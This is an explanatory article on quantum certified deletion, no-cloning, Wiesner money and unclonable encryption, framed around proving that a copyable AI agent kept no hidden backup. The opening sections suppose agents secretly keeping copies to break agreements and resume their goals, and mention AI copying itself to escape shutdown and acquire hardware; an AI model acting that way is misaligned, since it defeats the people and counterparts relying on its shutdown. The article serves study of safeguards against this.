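# Quantum certified deletion and unclonable cryptography as a remedy for copyable agents

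## Why an agent cannot prove it kept no copy, and what no-cloning offers

Unclonable cryptography is a branch of quantum cryptography that stores information in quantum states, which nobody can in general copy. By contrast, anyone who can read an ordinary digital file can copy it exactly. The field goes back to *Conjugate Coding*, a paper that the physicist Stephen Wiesner wrote around 1969 and published in 1983. It proposed banknotes that no forger could reproduce. Cryptographers have since extended the idea to encrypted messages, programs and signing keys. A related technique, certified deletion, lets the holder of an encrypted quantum message prove that its content can no longer be recovered.

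An agent here is a program together with its learned parameters, memory and goals, able to act and make agreements. All of this is data, so it can be copied. Suppose two agents working for rival firms agree to stop competing and hand their resources to a single successor built to pursue a compromise between their goals. The bargain holds only if both originals shut down. An agent that had secretly kept a backup could restart it later and pursue its old goals again at the other's expense, while the successor kept honouring the compromise. Each agent therefore wants proof that the other has kept no copy.

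### Copying leaves no trace

A signed statement of deletion is weak evidence because a cheating agent can easily send one. A log covers only the period when honest logging software was running, so it can miss an earlier backup. An erased disk is better evidence. A verifier who knows how much memory a machine has can fill all of it with fresh random data, read the data back, and conclude that the agent is no longer on that machine. However, this test can't rule out a copy stored on another machine or drive.

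No test of the agent alone can prove that it kept no copy. If an agent copied its files to a second drive last month, the originals are in exactly the same condition as if it had not, because reading a file does not change it. The agent can therefore answer every question and carry out every erasure just as it would have without the copy. Any test that accepts an agent that made no copy must accept one that did with the same probability, unless the test reaches the second drive.

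In *Proofs of No Intrusion*, Goyal and Raizes (2025) describe the same obstacle in data security. A company that has been hacked cannot prove that the hacker took nothing, because a perfect copy leaves no evidence. The review article *Quantum Money* describes the problem for digital cash, where someone can back up their computer, spend the money, restore the backup and spend the money again. An agent that collects its side of a bargain and then restores itself from a backup does much the same thing.

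People who worry about advanced AI have asked in online discussions whether developers could make a system uncopyable, since copying would help it escape shutdown and take over more hardware. Most of the proposed answers still require trust in someone or something else. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, and fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, could in principle let an agent run while encrypted. But the key can be copied too, and in a merger the party under suspicion may be the one holding it. Another suggestion is hardware that can load and run an agent's parameters but offers no way to read them out, much as security modules already guard cryptographic keys. That works as far as both sides trust the manufacturer and know that the agent never existed anywhere else. Quantum approaches rely on a law of physics for part of the protection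 that the trusted device would otherwise provide.

### Qubits and the no-cloning theorem

A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩, or in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. The spin of an electron is one example. Two superpositions matter especially:

|+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

The states |0⟩ and |1⟩ form the computational basis, and |+⟩ and |−⟩ form the Hadamard basis. Measuring a qubit in a chosen basis gives one of that basis's two states as the outcome and leaves the qubit in that state. The probability of each outcome is the squared size of the inner product between that outcome and the qubit's state before the measurement. The inner product measures how much two states overlap. Its size is 1 for identical states, 0 for perpendicular (orthogonal) ones, and 1/√2 for |0⟩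 and |+⟩.

A qubit in |+⟩ therefore always gives + when measured in the Hadamard basis, and the measurement leaves it unchanged. The same qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured in the computational basis, and is left in |0⟩ or |1⟩ accordingly. Measuring it again in the Hadamard basis then gives + or − at random. So a measurement in the wrong basis fails to reveal the original state and also destroys it. Wiesner called two bases conjugate when certainty about the outcome in one means complete uncertainty about the outcome in the other.

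The no-cloning theorem states that no physical process can turn one copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state into two. The proof needs only the fact that the evolution of an isolated quantum system preserves inner products. Suppose that a machine can copy both |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩. It starts with the original, a blank qubit |b⟩ and its own interior in a standard state |m⟩. It ends with two copies, and with its interior in a state that may depend on what it copied:

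|ψ⟩|b⟩|m⟩ → |ψ⟩|ψ⟩|m₁⟩

|φ⟩|b⟩|m⟩ → |φ⟩|φ⟩|m₂⟩

Before the process, the inner product of the two situations is ⟨ψ|φ⟩, because the blank and the interior are the same in both. Afterwards it is ⟨ψ|φ⟩² ⟨m₁|m₂⟩. These must be equal, so either ⟨ψ|φ⟩ is 0, or we can divide by it and get 1 = ⟨ψ|φ⟩⟨m₁|m₂⟩. No inner product of two states exceeds 1 in size, so the second case requires ⟨ψ|φ⟩ to have size 1, which makes |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩ the same state. One machine can therefore copy two different states only if they are orthogonal, and |0⟩ and |+⟩ are not.

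The survey *Uncloneable Cryptography* (Sattath, 2022) gives a proof that no machine can copy every quantum state. Because quantum evolution is linear, a machine that turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩ must turn |+⟩ into (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. This is an entangled pair, in which neither qubit has a definite state of its own, whereas a true copier would produce |+⟩|+⟩.

The no-cloning theorem does not protect classical data. A file is a string of 0s and 1s, and different strings correspond to orthogonal states, all of which the same machine copies perfectly. Writing an agent's parameters onto qubits as plain |0⟩s and |1⟩s would therefore give no protection.

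No-cloning also does not protect a state that someone knows how to prepare. Someone who knows that a qubit is in |−⟩ can prepare any number of further qubits in |−⟩ without touching the original. The maker of a quantum state usually knows how to prepare it again. This is a serious gap for an agent that encodes itself, since it could run the encoding twice. Closing the gap requires special states that not even their maker can duplicate.

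### Wiesner's money

Wiesner's banknote carries n qubits and a printed serial number. For each qubit, the bank picks one of the states |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩ at random and files its choices under the serial number. In Sattath's toy example, note number 9 holds five qubits in the states |1⟩, |−⟩, |+⟩, |−⟩ and |0⟩. To check a note, the bank looks up the record, measures each qubit in the basis of its recorded state, and accepts the note only if every result matches. A genuine note passes the check undisturbed, because every result is certain.

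A forger who wants to turn one genuine note into two does not know the bases, so the obvious attack is to guess a basis for each qubit, measure in it, and prepare two new qubits in the resulting state. Half the time the guess is right and both new qubits pass. When the guess is wrong, each passes with probability 1/2, so both pass with probability 1/4. The attack succeeds on each qubit with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8.

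A forger can do better by copying the state imperfectly without trying to learn it. In *Optimal counterfeiting attacks and generalizations for Wiesner's quantum money*, Molina, Vidick and Watrous (2012) give a process that spreads one qubit over two. Given |0⟩, it produces two qubits that, when measured, read 00 with probability 9/12, 11 with probability 1/12, and unequal values with probability 2/12. It copies the other three states equally well, each in its own basis, so both copies pass with probability 3/4. Molina and colleagues proved that no physical process has a higher success probability and that a forger gains nothing by attacking several qubits jointly. The best chance of turning one n-qubit note into two that both pass is therefore exactly (3/4)ⁿ, which is about one in 315 for n = 20 and three in ten trillion for n = 100.

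Wiesner worked out the 20-qubit case and got the same number, but his 3/4 was the chance that a single qubit, remade after a measurement in a guessed basis, would pass inspection. The later result is the chance that two notes both pass, which is what matters for copying. The security comes from the number of qubits the forger must get right at once. No choice of states could push the forger's chance per qubit below 2/3, because a general-purpose copier succeeds with that probability on every qubit state.

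The bound assumes that the forger gets no help from the bank, but careless checking can help a great deal. *Quantum Money* describes an attack that works if the bank returns notes that fail. The forger sets aside the first qubit of a good note, puts a random one in its place and submits the note. Half the time the note passes, and the bank's own measurement has then put the substitute into the correct state, so the forger has two good qubits. If the note fails, the forger swaps in another random qubit and tries again. Each qubit takes two attempts on average, so copying a 20-qubit note takes about 40. Returning only the notes that pass is also insecure, according to *Quantum Technology for Economists* (2020). A later proposal has the bank issue a fresh quantum state after every successful check.

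Molina and colleagues also analysed a version in which the holder never sends the note to the bank. The bank sends a random list of bases, and the holder measures the qubits in those bases and replies with the results. A successful check uses up the note. For a note of n qubits, a forger's best chance of passing two such checks is (3/4 + √2/8)ⁿ, or roughly 0.927ⁿ. That is still 22 percent at 20 qubits, but it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The holder's reply resembles a deletion certificate, the classical string by which the holder of a quantum ciphertext proves that its content has gone. In both cases, the holder gives up a quantum state to produce a string of bits that only someone holding that state could reliably have produced.

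### Reading an answer without spending the state

The more uncertain the answer, the more a measurement damages the quantum state. When the answer is nearly certain, the state survives almost intact and can be used again. If every use destroyed the state, a quantum program could give only one answer and a quantum agent could take only one action.

Suppose one answer has probability 1 − ε. Measuring the answer removes the part of the state that disagrees with it, which is tiny when ε is small, and leaves a state whose squared overlap with the original is 1 − ε. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* states the gentle measurement lemma, which guarantees that one can then recover a state within √ε of the original in trace distance. To recover this state, the user runs the program, records only the answer, and then runs the computation backwards. Trace distance limits how much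 the probability of any later measurement result can shift. If a program gives the wrong answer once in a trillion runs, a single run shifts later probabilities by at most one in a million, and a thousand runs shift them by at most one in a thousand.

In his after-dinner talk *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, Aaronson (2016) concluded from the lemma that if quantum money and copy-protected programs are possible at all, reusable versions are possible too. The lemma also helps an attacker, who can query a protected program repeatedly and keep the answers, which are ordinary copyable data.

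### From the theorem to cryptography

The no-cloning theorem forbids making two perfect copies of an unknown state, but a cheater can succeed with less. Two programs with very different quantum states may give the same answers, and a few bits recorded before a deletion may be enough to recover a message afterwards. Suppose a qubit stores a secret bit as |0⟩ or |1⟩, and its holder knows that it is in the computational basis. The holder can measure the qubit and write down the bit without cloning anything. Cryptographers therefore have to rule out any two useful states, whether or not they are identical.

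They do so by defining security as a game. In Goyal and Raizes's game, a server holding an encrypted message splits everything it has into two parts. It must use one part to convince a client that no theft has occurred. The other part goes to a hacker, who then receives the decryption key and unlimited computing power. The server and hacker win if the client is convinced and the hacker also identifies the message. The scheme is secure if their chance of winning is negligible however the server makes the split. This guarantee is much closer to what an agent's counterpart would want to know than the no-cloning theorem alone is.

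Protection against copying is also weaker when the forger can run the verification test. Wiesner's bank keeps its records secret, but money that any shopkeeper can check needs a public test, and a forger with unlimited time could feed random states into it until one passed. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011) therefore rules out protection against unlimited computing power for both publicly verifiable money and copy-protected programs. At best, such schemes can make copying take too long to be practical. *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (2012) proves a "complexity-theoretic" no-cloning theorem of this kind. A forger with one copy of an n-qubit state and a black box that recognises it can need on the order of 2^(n/2) uses of the box to make a second copy, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 qubits. The black box is an idealisation, though, since a forger can study the inner workings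 of a real verification program.

Cryptographers call a scheme unconditionally secure if no amount of computing power breaks it, as with Wiesner's money under the conditions above. A scheme is computationally secure if breaking it would take infeasibly long, assuming some mathematical problem is hard. Some proofs rely on a random oracle, an ideal random function that every party can query but nobody can inspect. Real systems replace it with a concrete hash function, which the proof does not strictly cover. A proof in the plain model uses no such idealized shared object.

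One of two computational assumptions that come up repeatedly in unclonable cryptography is that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. In LWE, someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many random linear equations in them, modulo some integer q, each with a small random error added. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) states the assumption that no efficient algorithm, classical or quantum, can find the secret from the noisy equations or even tell them from random numbers. The main reason for believing this is Oded Regev's result, summarised in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), that an efficient attack on average instances of LWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of certain problems about lattices, which are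 regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. A maker can publish an obfuscated verification program, so iO can replace the black box in public tests. But it is a much stronger assumption. Goyal and Raizes call the form that must resist quantum computers "quite a strong assumption", and Sattath noted in 2022 that nobody had derived it from standard ones.

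Recent events show that such assumptions can weaken. In November 2026 Anthropic shared with cryptographers a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured variants of LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which is only somewhat slower than what counts as efficient. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, found no practical threat to current standards at present in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It also judged that the work had strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, the kind behind plain LWE. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found unrelated weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that now protects the internet.

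An agent's promise to be gone must hold indefinitely. A hidden copy of an encrypted file can be kept until someone breaks the encryption, so a proof of deletion is of little use to the other agent unless it still holds after that.

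## Encrypted data whose deletion can be proved

A proof of deletion remains valid after the cipher is broken only if the deletion destroyed the information itself. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, designed an encryption scheme with this property. Alice sends Bob a ciphertext made partly of qubits. Bob can later measure the qubits in a specified way and send Alice the results, which prove that he can no longer recover the message even if he obtains the key. Broadbent and Islam compare the ciphertext to a locked safe. If Bob returns the safe before he gets the key, this proves that he will never read its contents.

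Alice uses the same four states as Wiesner's banknotes. She picks a random string of bits and a random string of bases θ, and prepares one qubit for each bit. She encodes the bit in the computational basis, as |0⟩ or |1⟩, where θ is 0, and in the Hadamard basis, as |+⟩ or |−⟩, where θ is 1. The computational-basis bits hide the message, and the Hadamard-basis bits serve as checks. Alice hashes the computational-basis bits into a shorter string, so that partial knowledge of them is useless, and XORs the result with the message. (XOR gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones.) She also adds a fresh random string known only to holders of the key.

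To delete, Bob measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends Alice the results. She compares only those at the check positions with her records. Bob does not know which positions she will check, so he has to measure all of them this way, which destroys the bits that hid the message. His reply is an ordinary string of bits, whereas an earlier scheme by Dominique Unruh required the recipient to send back the quantum state itself.

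No amount of computing power breaks Broadbent and Islam's scheme, but Alice and Bob must share a secret key at least as long as the message and can use it only once. Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, removed that restriction with a simpler design. To encrypt a single bit b, Alice sends

|x⟩_θ together with Enc(θ, b ⊕ p)

Here |x⟩_θ means the bits x encoded in the bases θ, and ⊕ means XOR. The bit p is the parity of the computational-basis bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Enc can be any standard encryption scheme that resists quantum computers. Someone with the key decrypts the ciphertext to get θ and b ⊕ p, measures the computational-basis qubits to find p, and recovers b.

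### An eight-qubit example

Suppose Alice wants to send b = 1 and picks θ = 01100101 and x = 10110011. Positions 1, 4, 5 and 7 are data qubits, in the computational basis, and positions 2, 3, 6 and 8 are check qubits, in the Hadamard basis. The eight states are

|1⟩ |+⟩ |−⟩ |1⟩ |0⟩ |+⟩ |1⟩ |−⟩

The data bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so p = 1 and the masked bit b ⊕ p is 0. Alice sends the qubits with an encryption of θ and this 0.

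If Bob deletes honestly, his Hadamard measurements always give 0, 1, 0 and 1 at the four check positions, and they give uniformly random bits at the four data positions. He might send 00110001, which Alice accepts. If he obtains the key the next day, he learns θ and the masked bit, but he no longer has anything that depends on the data bits, so his best guess at b is right half the time.

If Bob cheats by measuring every qubit in the computational basis, he learns all four data bits and can work out b as soon as he gets the key. But his results at the four check positions are random, so the chance that they all match Alice's records is only 1 in 16.

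He can do better by compromising. There is a basis halfway between the two, tilted by 22.5 degrees from each, that gives the correct bit with probability cos²(22.5°) ≈ 0.854 for all four states. Bob's certificate then passes with probability 0.854⁴, or about 53 percent. To find b he needs the parity of the four data bits, which he gets right whenever he has made an even number of errors. The probability of that is

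½ × (1 + (2 × 0.854 − 1)⁴) = ½ × (1 + ¼) = 62.5 percent

Both cheats become useless as Alice adds qubits. The table assumes that half of them are data and half are checks.

| Qubits | Computational-basis cheat passes | Halfway cheat passes | Halfway cheat guesses b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 16 | 53% | 62.5% |
| 40 | 1 in a million | 4.2% | 50.05% |
| 128 | 1 in 18 billion billion | 1 in 25,000 | 50.00000001% |

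The values in the last column result from the parity. Someone who knows 63 of the 64 data bits but has no information about the other bit knows nothing about the parity of all 64.

### The security game

Bob could also cheat by entangling the qubits with a quantum memory and deciding later what to measure. Broadbent and Islam therefore define security by a game that allows any strategy. An attacker chooses a message. A challenger encrypts either that message or a string of zeros, and sends the ciphertext. The attacker replies with a certificate, then receives the key and guesses which one was encrypted. The scheme is secure if the probability that the certificate passes and the attacker answers "the real message" is almost the same in both cases.

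In the eight-qubit example, with b = 1 as the message and b = 0 as the dummy, the two probabilities are equal for honest deletion. They differ by 6 percentage points for the computational-basis cheat and by 13 for the halfway cheat, so the halfway cheat is the better attack. At 128 qubits, the halfway cheat's advantage is about one in a hundred trillion.

The definition concerns the probability that Bob both passes the check and guesses correctly. Broadbent and Islam warn against asking instead how much he knows given that his certificate passed, because he can always leave the ciphertext untouched and send a random string. With 64 check qubits, that string will almost never pass, but if it does, he still has the entire message. No scheme with a certificate of fixed length could rule this out. A valid certificate is therefore very strong statistical evidence of deletion, though the evidence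 would be weaker if Alice let Bob try again after each failure.

The attacker gets the key only after sending the certificate, because Alice must keep θ secret until then. If Bob knew θ earlier, he would measure positions 1, 4, 5 and 7 in the computational basis to read b, and the other four in the Hadamard basis to pass Alice's check every time.

### Why the content stays hidden

Broadbent and Islam's proof uses an uncertainty relation. For n qubits, the uncertainty about the result of a computational-basis measurement plus the uncertainty about the result of a Hadamard-basis measurement is at least n bits. If Bob can predict the Hadamard results well enough to pass the check reliably, his uncertainty about the data bits must be large, and the hash function turns this into almost complete ignorance of the message.

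Bartusek and Khurana's scheme is harder to analyse because Bob also holds an encryption of θ. With unlimited time he could break that encryption, learn θ and read b, so his ciphertext fully determines b before deletion, and the proof has to show that b is gone afterwards. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* that the obvious argument is circular. The parity p looks random only if θ is hidden. But the ciphertext also contains b ⊕ p, which depends on θ, so proving that θ is hidden seems to require already knowing that p looks random.

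Bartusek and Khurana avoid this circularity by changing the game in ways that the attacker cannot exploit. The challenger first replaces b ⊕ p with a random bit, and cancels the game at the end if this bit is wrong. That happens half the time, so the change at most halves the attacker's advantage. The challenger also creates an entangled pair for each position, instead of preparing a qubit in a definite state, then sends one half and keeps the other. Measuring the kept half in the right basis fixes the value of x at that position. The attacker cannot tell when this measurement happens, so the challenger can wait until the certificate has arrived. Now b affects only the final decision to cancel. If p looks uniformly random to the attacker, so does that decision, and the attacker has learned nothing about b.

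To see why p is a fair coin, suppose the ciphertext encrypted zeros instead of θ. The check positions would then be a random sample that the attacker could not predict. A certificate that is correct at all of them is almost certainly correct at most of the other positions too. So if the challenger measured its kept data qubits in the Hadamard basis, the results would match the certificate at more than half the positions.

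This partial agreement is enough to make the parity p exactly random. The kept data qubits are in a superposition of Hadamard-basis strings, each differing from the certificate in fewer than half the places. Swapping |+⟩ and |−⟩ at every position makes each string differ from the certificate in more than half the places, so the new state is orthogonal to the old one. The inner product of the two states is therefore zero. It also equals the probability that p is 0 minus the probability that p is 1, so both values are equally likely, even to someone who has everything the attacker kept.

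The real ciphertext contains an encryption of θ, but the challenger can quickly test whether the kept qubits agree with the certificate. If the result depended noticeably on whether the ciphertext encrypted θ or zeros, running the game would be a fast way to break Enc. An attacker who cannot break Enc before sending the certificate is therefore caught in the same way, and the leftover state contains almost no information about b.

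After a valid deletion certificate is produced, the content stays hidden even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers call this guarantee everlasting security, and Chung and colleagues describe it as the standard notion of certified deletion today. Earlier public-key schemes ensured only that an attacker with limited computing power would learn nothing from a leaked key.

The proof gives only a weak guarantee for small systems. Bartusek and Khurana bound the chance that a passing certificate disagrees with at least half of the data positions by 4e^(−λ/128), where λ is the number of qubits. At 128 qubits this bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing, and it falls to one in a billion only at about 2,800 qubits. The two cheats above fail with far fewer qubits, so the bound is probably loose, but a cautious verifier would still want about 2,800.

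Everlasting security means that Alice has to worry about the encryption only until Bob deletes the quantum ciphertext. If someone breaks Enc a year later, Bob gains nothing. But if he had secretly broken Enc before he sent the certificate, he could have read θ and cheated without any risk of failing. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December 2026 that the weaknesses they had found in deployed cryptography "have always existed", so files protected only by the affected methods were vulnerable from the day they were encrypted. Alice must be confident that the encryption was still sound on the day of deletion, and she must insist on receiving the certificate by then.

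### Public keys, encrypted computation and long messages

With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message to Bob using a key that he publishes, and only Bob's private key opens it. Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues built the first public-key version of certified deletion in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021). They encrypted the message with Broadbent and Islam's scheme and encrypted that scheme's one-time key with a public-key scheme. A cloud server can then store the ciphertext while somebody else keeps the private key, and the owner can reuse one key pair for many files.

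Hiroka and colleagues could not prove this combination secure for ordinary public-key encryption, even though it looks secure. The proof requires replacing the encrypted one-time key with zeros, and the attacker, who later receives the private key, would notice the replacement. They instead used a kind of encryption in which someone can make a fake ciphertext first and later choose a private key that decrypts it to any desired value. Their version of attribute-based encryption, in which a user's key opens only the files an access policy permits, also needed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

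Bartusek and Khurana's method needs neither. They choose a public-key or attribute-based scheme as Enc, and certified deletion follows from the same theorem. The method also works for fully homomorphic encryption. A client with a weak computer could send encrypted data to a powerful server, get the result of a calculation, then demand proof that the server had deleted the data. For this version they assume that plain LWE is hard, and the quantum attack that CIRG assessed does not affect that assumption.

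The server must compute without measuring anything along the way. It returns the register that holds the encrypted answer, and the client reads the answer gently and sends the register back. The server then runs the computation in reverse to restore the original ciphertext, measures it in the Hadamard basis and sends the certificate. The server can't save a classical encryption of the data during the computation, to break years later, and still pass the check. The computation produces a superposition of many different encryptions of the same data, and picking out one of them requires a measurement that damages the state, which prevents the server from reversing the computation.

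The guarantee covers a server that computes as instructed and turns dishonest only afterwards. In 2022 Bartusek and Khurana left open the case of a server that also cheats during the computation. Their work certifies the deletion of the client's data, but certifying the deletion of a program that its user can run needs different constructions.

For longer messages, the method encrypts each bit separately. With λ set to 128, a message of a million bits takes 128 million qubits. This inefficiency comes from the security proof, which replaces part of the ciphertext with a random guess. Guessing one bit weakens the security bound by a factor of 2, but guessing a million bits at once would weaken it by a factor of 2 to the power of a million, making it meaningless.

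Chung and colleagues solved this in October 2026. They replaced the single parity with many different sums of the data values, computed in a larger number system than 0 and 1. They prove security by guessing one part of the message at a time and showing that the rest of the ciphertext reveals too little to help the attacker. For messages much longer than λ, the scheme can use only slightly more qubits than the message has bits. This is the first such result in the plain model that keeps everlasting security.

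### Certificates that anyone can check

In the schemes so far, only someone who knows θ and the check bits can verify a certificate. Alice could therefore reject a valid certificate and accuse Bob of cheating, and Bob could not prove otherwise to a court or a third agent. Publishing θ in advance would let Bob produce a valid certificate without deleting the data.

Hiroka and colleagues gave the first publicly verifiable scheme. It uses one-shot signatures, in which a quantum signing key can sign only one message. A signature on the bit 0 decrypts the data, and a signature on the bit 1 serves as the deletion certificate. Bob can produce only one of these signatures. The construction depends on a strong form of witness encryption, which locks a message so that any solution to a stated puzzle unlocks it.

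A later method by Kitagawa and colleagues needs only ordinary digital signatures. Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal (2026) use it in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More*. It swaps the two bases, so that the Hadamard bits hide the message and Bob deletes by measuring in the computational basis. Before sending the qubits, Alice attaches a signature to them in superposition. Each computational-basis string in the state comes with its own valid signature:

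|m⟩|0…0⟩ → |m⟩|signature of m⟩

When Bob measures to delete the message, he gets a random string and its signature, which anyone can check with Alice's public verification key. If he instead measures in the Hadamard basis to read the message, he gets no signed string and cannot forge one without Alice's secret signing key. If someone breaks the signature scheme, forgery becomes possible, so a certificate that first appears after the break does not prove deletion. A third party relying on an old certificate also needs evidence of when Bob produced it.

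Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, achieved public verification for a client who has no quantum equipment at all. The client chooses a function that gives the same output y for two inputs x₀ and x₁, where finding both inputs is hard without a secret trapdoor. By exchanging ordinary messages with the client, the server prepares the state

|0, x₀⟩ + (−1)^p |1, x₁⟩

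The sign p hides the message. To delete the message, the server measures in the computational basis, which erases the sign and yields one of the two inputs. Anyone can check that this input gives y. A client can also retrieve a file and have the server delete it in the same exchange, so the server cannot read it even if the key leaks later.

Kalai and Raizes think everlasting security is unlikely to be achievable for any scheme with a purely classical upload, because the server can keep the messages exchanged during the upload forever. Those messages determine which state the server prepared, so with enough computing power the server could work out the state and make it again. Two agents that want lasting proof of each other's deletion therefore have a strong reason to send real qubits.

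### Doing without public-key assumptions or a central authority

Two schemes from 2026 reduce what the parties must trust before deletion. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (Dey and Safavi-Naini, 2026) avoids the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption. Hybrid encryption uses one method to agree on a short key and a second, faster one to encrypt the data. In this design, Alice and Bob start with correlated private random strings, and an eavesdropper may know something about both. They use the strings to agree on a key that no amount of computing power can reveal, then encrypt the data with a scheme that supports certified deletion.

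If the second step uses a one-time pad, the scheme is unconditionally secure, but the key must be as long as the data. If it combines quantum states with AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, a short key can protect a message of any length. The encryption is then computationally secure before deletion and everlastingly secure afterwards, provided nobody breaks AES before the certificate arrives. Someone must also supply the correlated strings beforehand, which may be difficult if the two agents have just met.

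Murshid and colleagues address the need to trust whoever issues the keys. In ordinary attribute-based encryption, a central authority issues everyone's keys, so a thief who compromises it can read everything. In the registered form, users generate their own keys and give only the public halves to a curator, who combines them into one master public key and holds no secrets. Rival agents could use such a system without trusting a common key issuer.

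Murshid and colleagues built four versions, with private or public verification and with or without everlasting security. The versions without everlasting security use iO, and the publicly verifiable one also needs witness encryption and one-shot signatures. The everlasting versions need only a registered scheme that resists quantum computers, plus signatures for public verification. They are simpler despite their stronger guarantee because they use Bartusek and Khurana's theorem directly.

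### Reading first and deleting afterwards

A certificate does not show that the data went unread. If Bob has the key before he deletes, he can read the message, write it down, and still produce a valid certificate. In the eight-qubit example, he can do both by measuring each qubit in its correct basis.

No usable encryption scheme can prevent this. Murshid and colleagues give a general argument from the gentle measurement lemma. Decrypting with the right key must give the correct message almost every time, so Bob can read the message, restore the ciphertext and delete it as if he had never opened it. Hiroka and colleagues also call this "attack" unavoidable. Deletion and decryption exclude each other only if deletion comes first, although Dey and Safavi-Naini describe them as mutually exclusive choices.

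Certified deletion therefore works when one party holds the encrypted data and another holds the key until the certificate arrives. A storage company that never receives its customers' keys fits this pattern. An agent deleting itself doesn't, because it has been running on its own unencrypted parameters and could have copied them at any time before they were encrypted into a quantum ciphertext. If the agent did the encryption itself, it also knows θ and can pass the check without destroying anything.

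The scheme could still help with part of a merger. One agent could give the other an encrypted copy of some sensitive data as security for the deal and keep the key. If the deal fell through, the second agent could prove that it had deleted the copy unread, and the proof would hold even if the key leaked later. The proof would cover only the ciphertext that the first agent prepared, not other copies of the same data.

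### Evidence that survives deletion

Deletion can also leave evidence that the data once existed. Çakan, Goyal and Raizes (2024) studied this problem in *How to Delete Without a Trace*, mainly for digital signatures. In a revocable signature scheme, the signer can ask the holder to delete a signature and prove the deletion. Afterward, the holder can no longer produce a signature that passes the official test. But in one recent scheme, each signature consists of a quantum token and an ordinary signature that ties the token to the message. Deletion destroys only the token, so the holder can keep the ordinary signature and show it to anyone as proof that the signer once signed the message. Çakan and colleagues found that all existing constructions had this weakness.

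They proposed a stricter goal, certified deniability. After deletion, whatever the holder has left must be something the holder could have produced without ever receiving the signature. If the holder has deleted every signature, the definition requires that even the number the signer gave out stay hidden. In their example, two parties to a contract can prove its terms in court while it is in force. When it ends, each deletes the other's signature, and neither can show afterwards that the contract existed.

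Their starting idea is to sign a scrambled value computed from the message and a random string, and to store the string only in the quantum part. Deleting the quantum part forces the holder to lose the string, and without it nobody can connect the scrambled value to the message. A first version fails too often because a holder can delete most of the pieces honestly and risk keeping one. Their final constructions avoid this, but the proofs assume an ideal random function. Çakan and colleagues also showed that no proof that treats the attacker as a black box can work in the plain model, so removing the ideal-function assumption will need different methods.

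Encryption already meets this kind of definition. After a valid deletion, what remains of a real message looks the same as what remains of a fixed dummy message, and with public-key encryption anyone could have encrypted the dummy. The definition is harder to meet when the holder is supposed to learn something before deleting, as with a signature that people have to check. A working agent has the same problem, because others see its answers and actions while it runs, and deleting its parameters would not remove the records they kept.

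## Encrypted messages that two separated readers cannot both recover

Certified deletion depends on the holder's cooperation, because a holder who never sends a certificate can keep the ciphertext and wait for the key. Unclonable encryption limits even an uncooperative holder, who cannot split the ciphertext so that two separated parties, later given the key, both read the message. Ordinary ciphers lack this property because anyone can copy their ciphertexts.

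### The splitting game

*Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, 2026) traces the idea of unclonable encryption to Daniel Gottesman's work in 2003 and its present definition to Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord in 2020. The definition is a game in which Alice plays against three attackers, a cloner and two receivers named Bob and Charlie. Alice encrypts a message under a random key and gives the ciphertext to the cloner, who does not know the key. The cloner performs any quantum operation on it, then gives one part of the result to Bob and the other to Charlie. The two parts may be entangled, but Bob and Charlie cannot communicate after receiving them. Alice then reveals the key to both, and the attackers win if Bob and Charlie each name the message correctly. If the two could communicate, the game would be trivial, because Bob could decrypt the message and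 tell Charlie.

In the "search" version of the game, the message is a random string of n bits and both parties must recover all of it. Broadbent and Lord's scheme for this version uses the four states from Wiesner's banknotes. Alice writes each message bit on one qubit in a randomly chosen basis, and the list of bases is the key. The attackers' best chance of winning is exactly (cos²(π/8))ⁿ, or about 0.854ⁿ. They can reach it by having the cloner measure every qubit in the halfway basis from the eight-qubit example above and send the results to both Bob and Charlie. They win 4.2 percent of the time for a 20-bit message and about once in 7.5 million tries for a 100-bit one.

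This guarantee still allows serious leaks. The same measurement gives both parties the first bit of the message with probability 0.854, however long the message is. Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026) point out in *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states* that this bit could be the answer to a sensitive yes/no question.

The "decision" version of the game rules out such leaks. The attackers choose two messages, Alice encrypts one of them at random, and Bob and Charlie must both say which. They can win half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance, or by having the cloner pass the whole ciphertext to Bob, who decrypts it, while Charlie guesses at random. A scheme is secure if no attack beats 1/2 by more than a negligible amount. Under such a scheme, if Bob is always right, Charlie can do no better than guess at random. Cryptographers call a one-bit scheme that meets this standard an unclonable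 bit.

### Why a single bit was hard to protect

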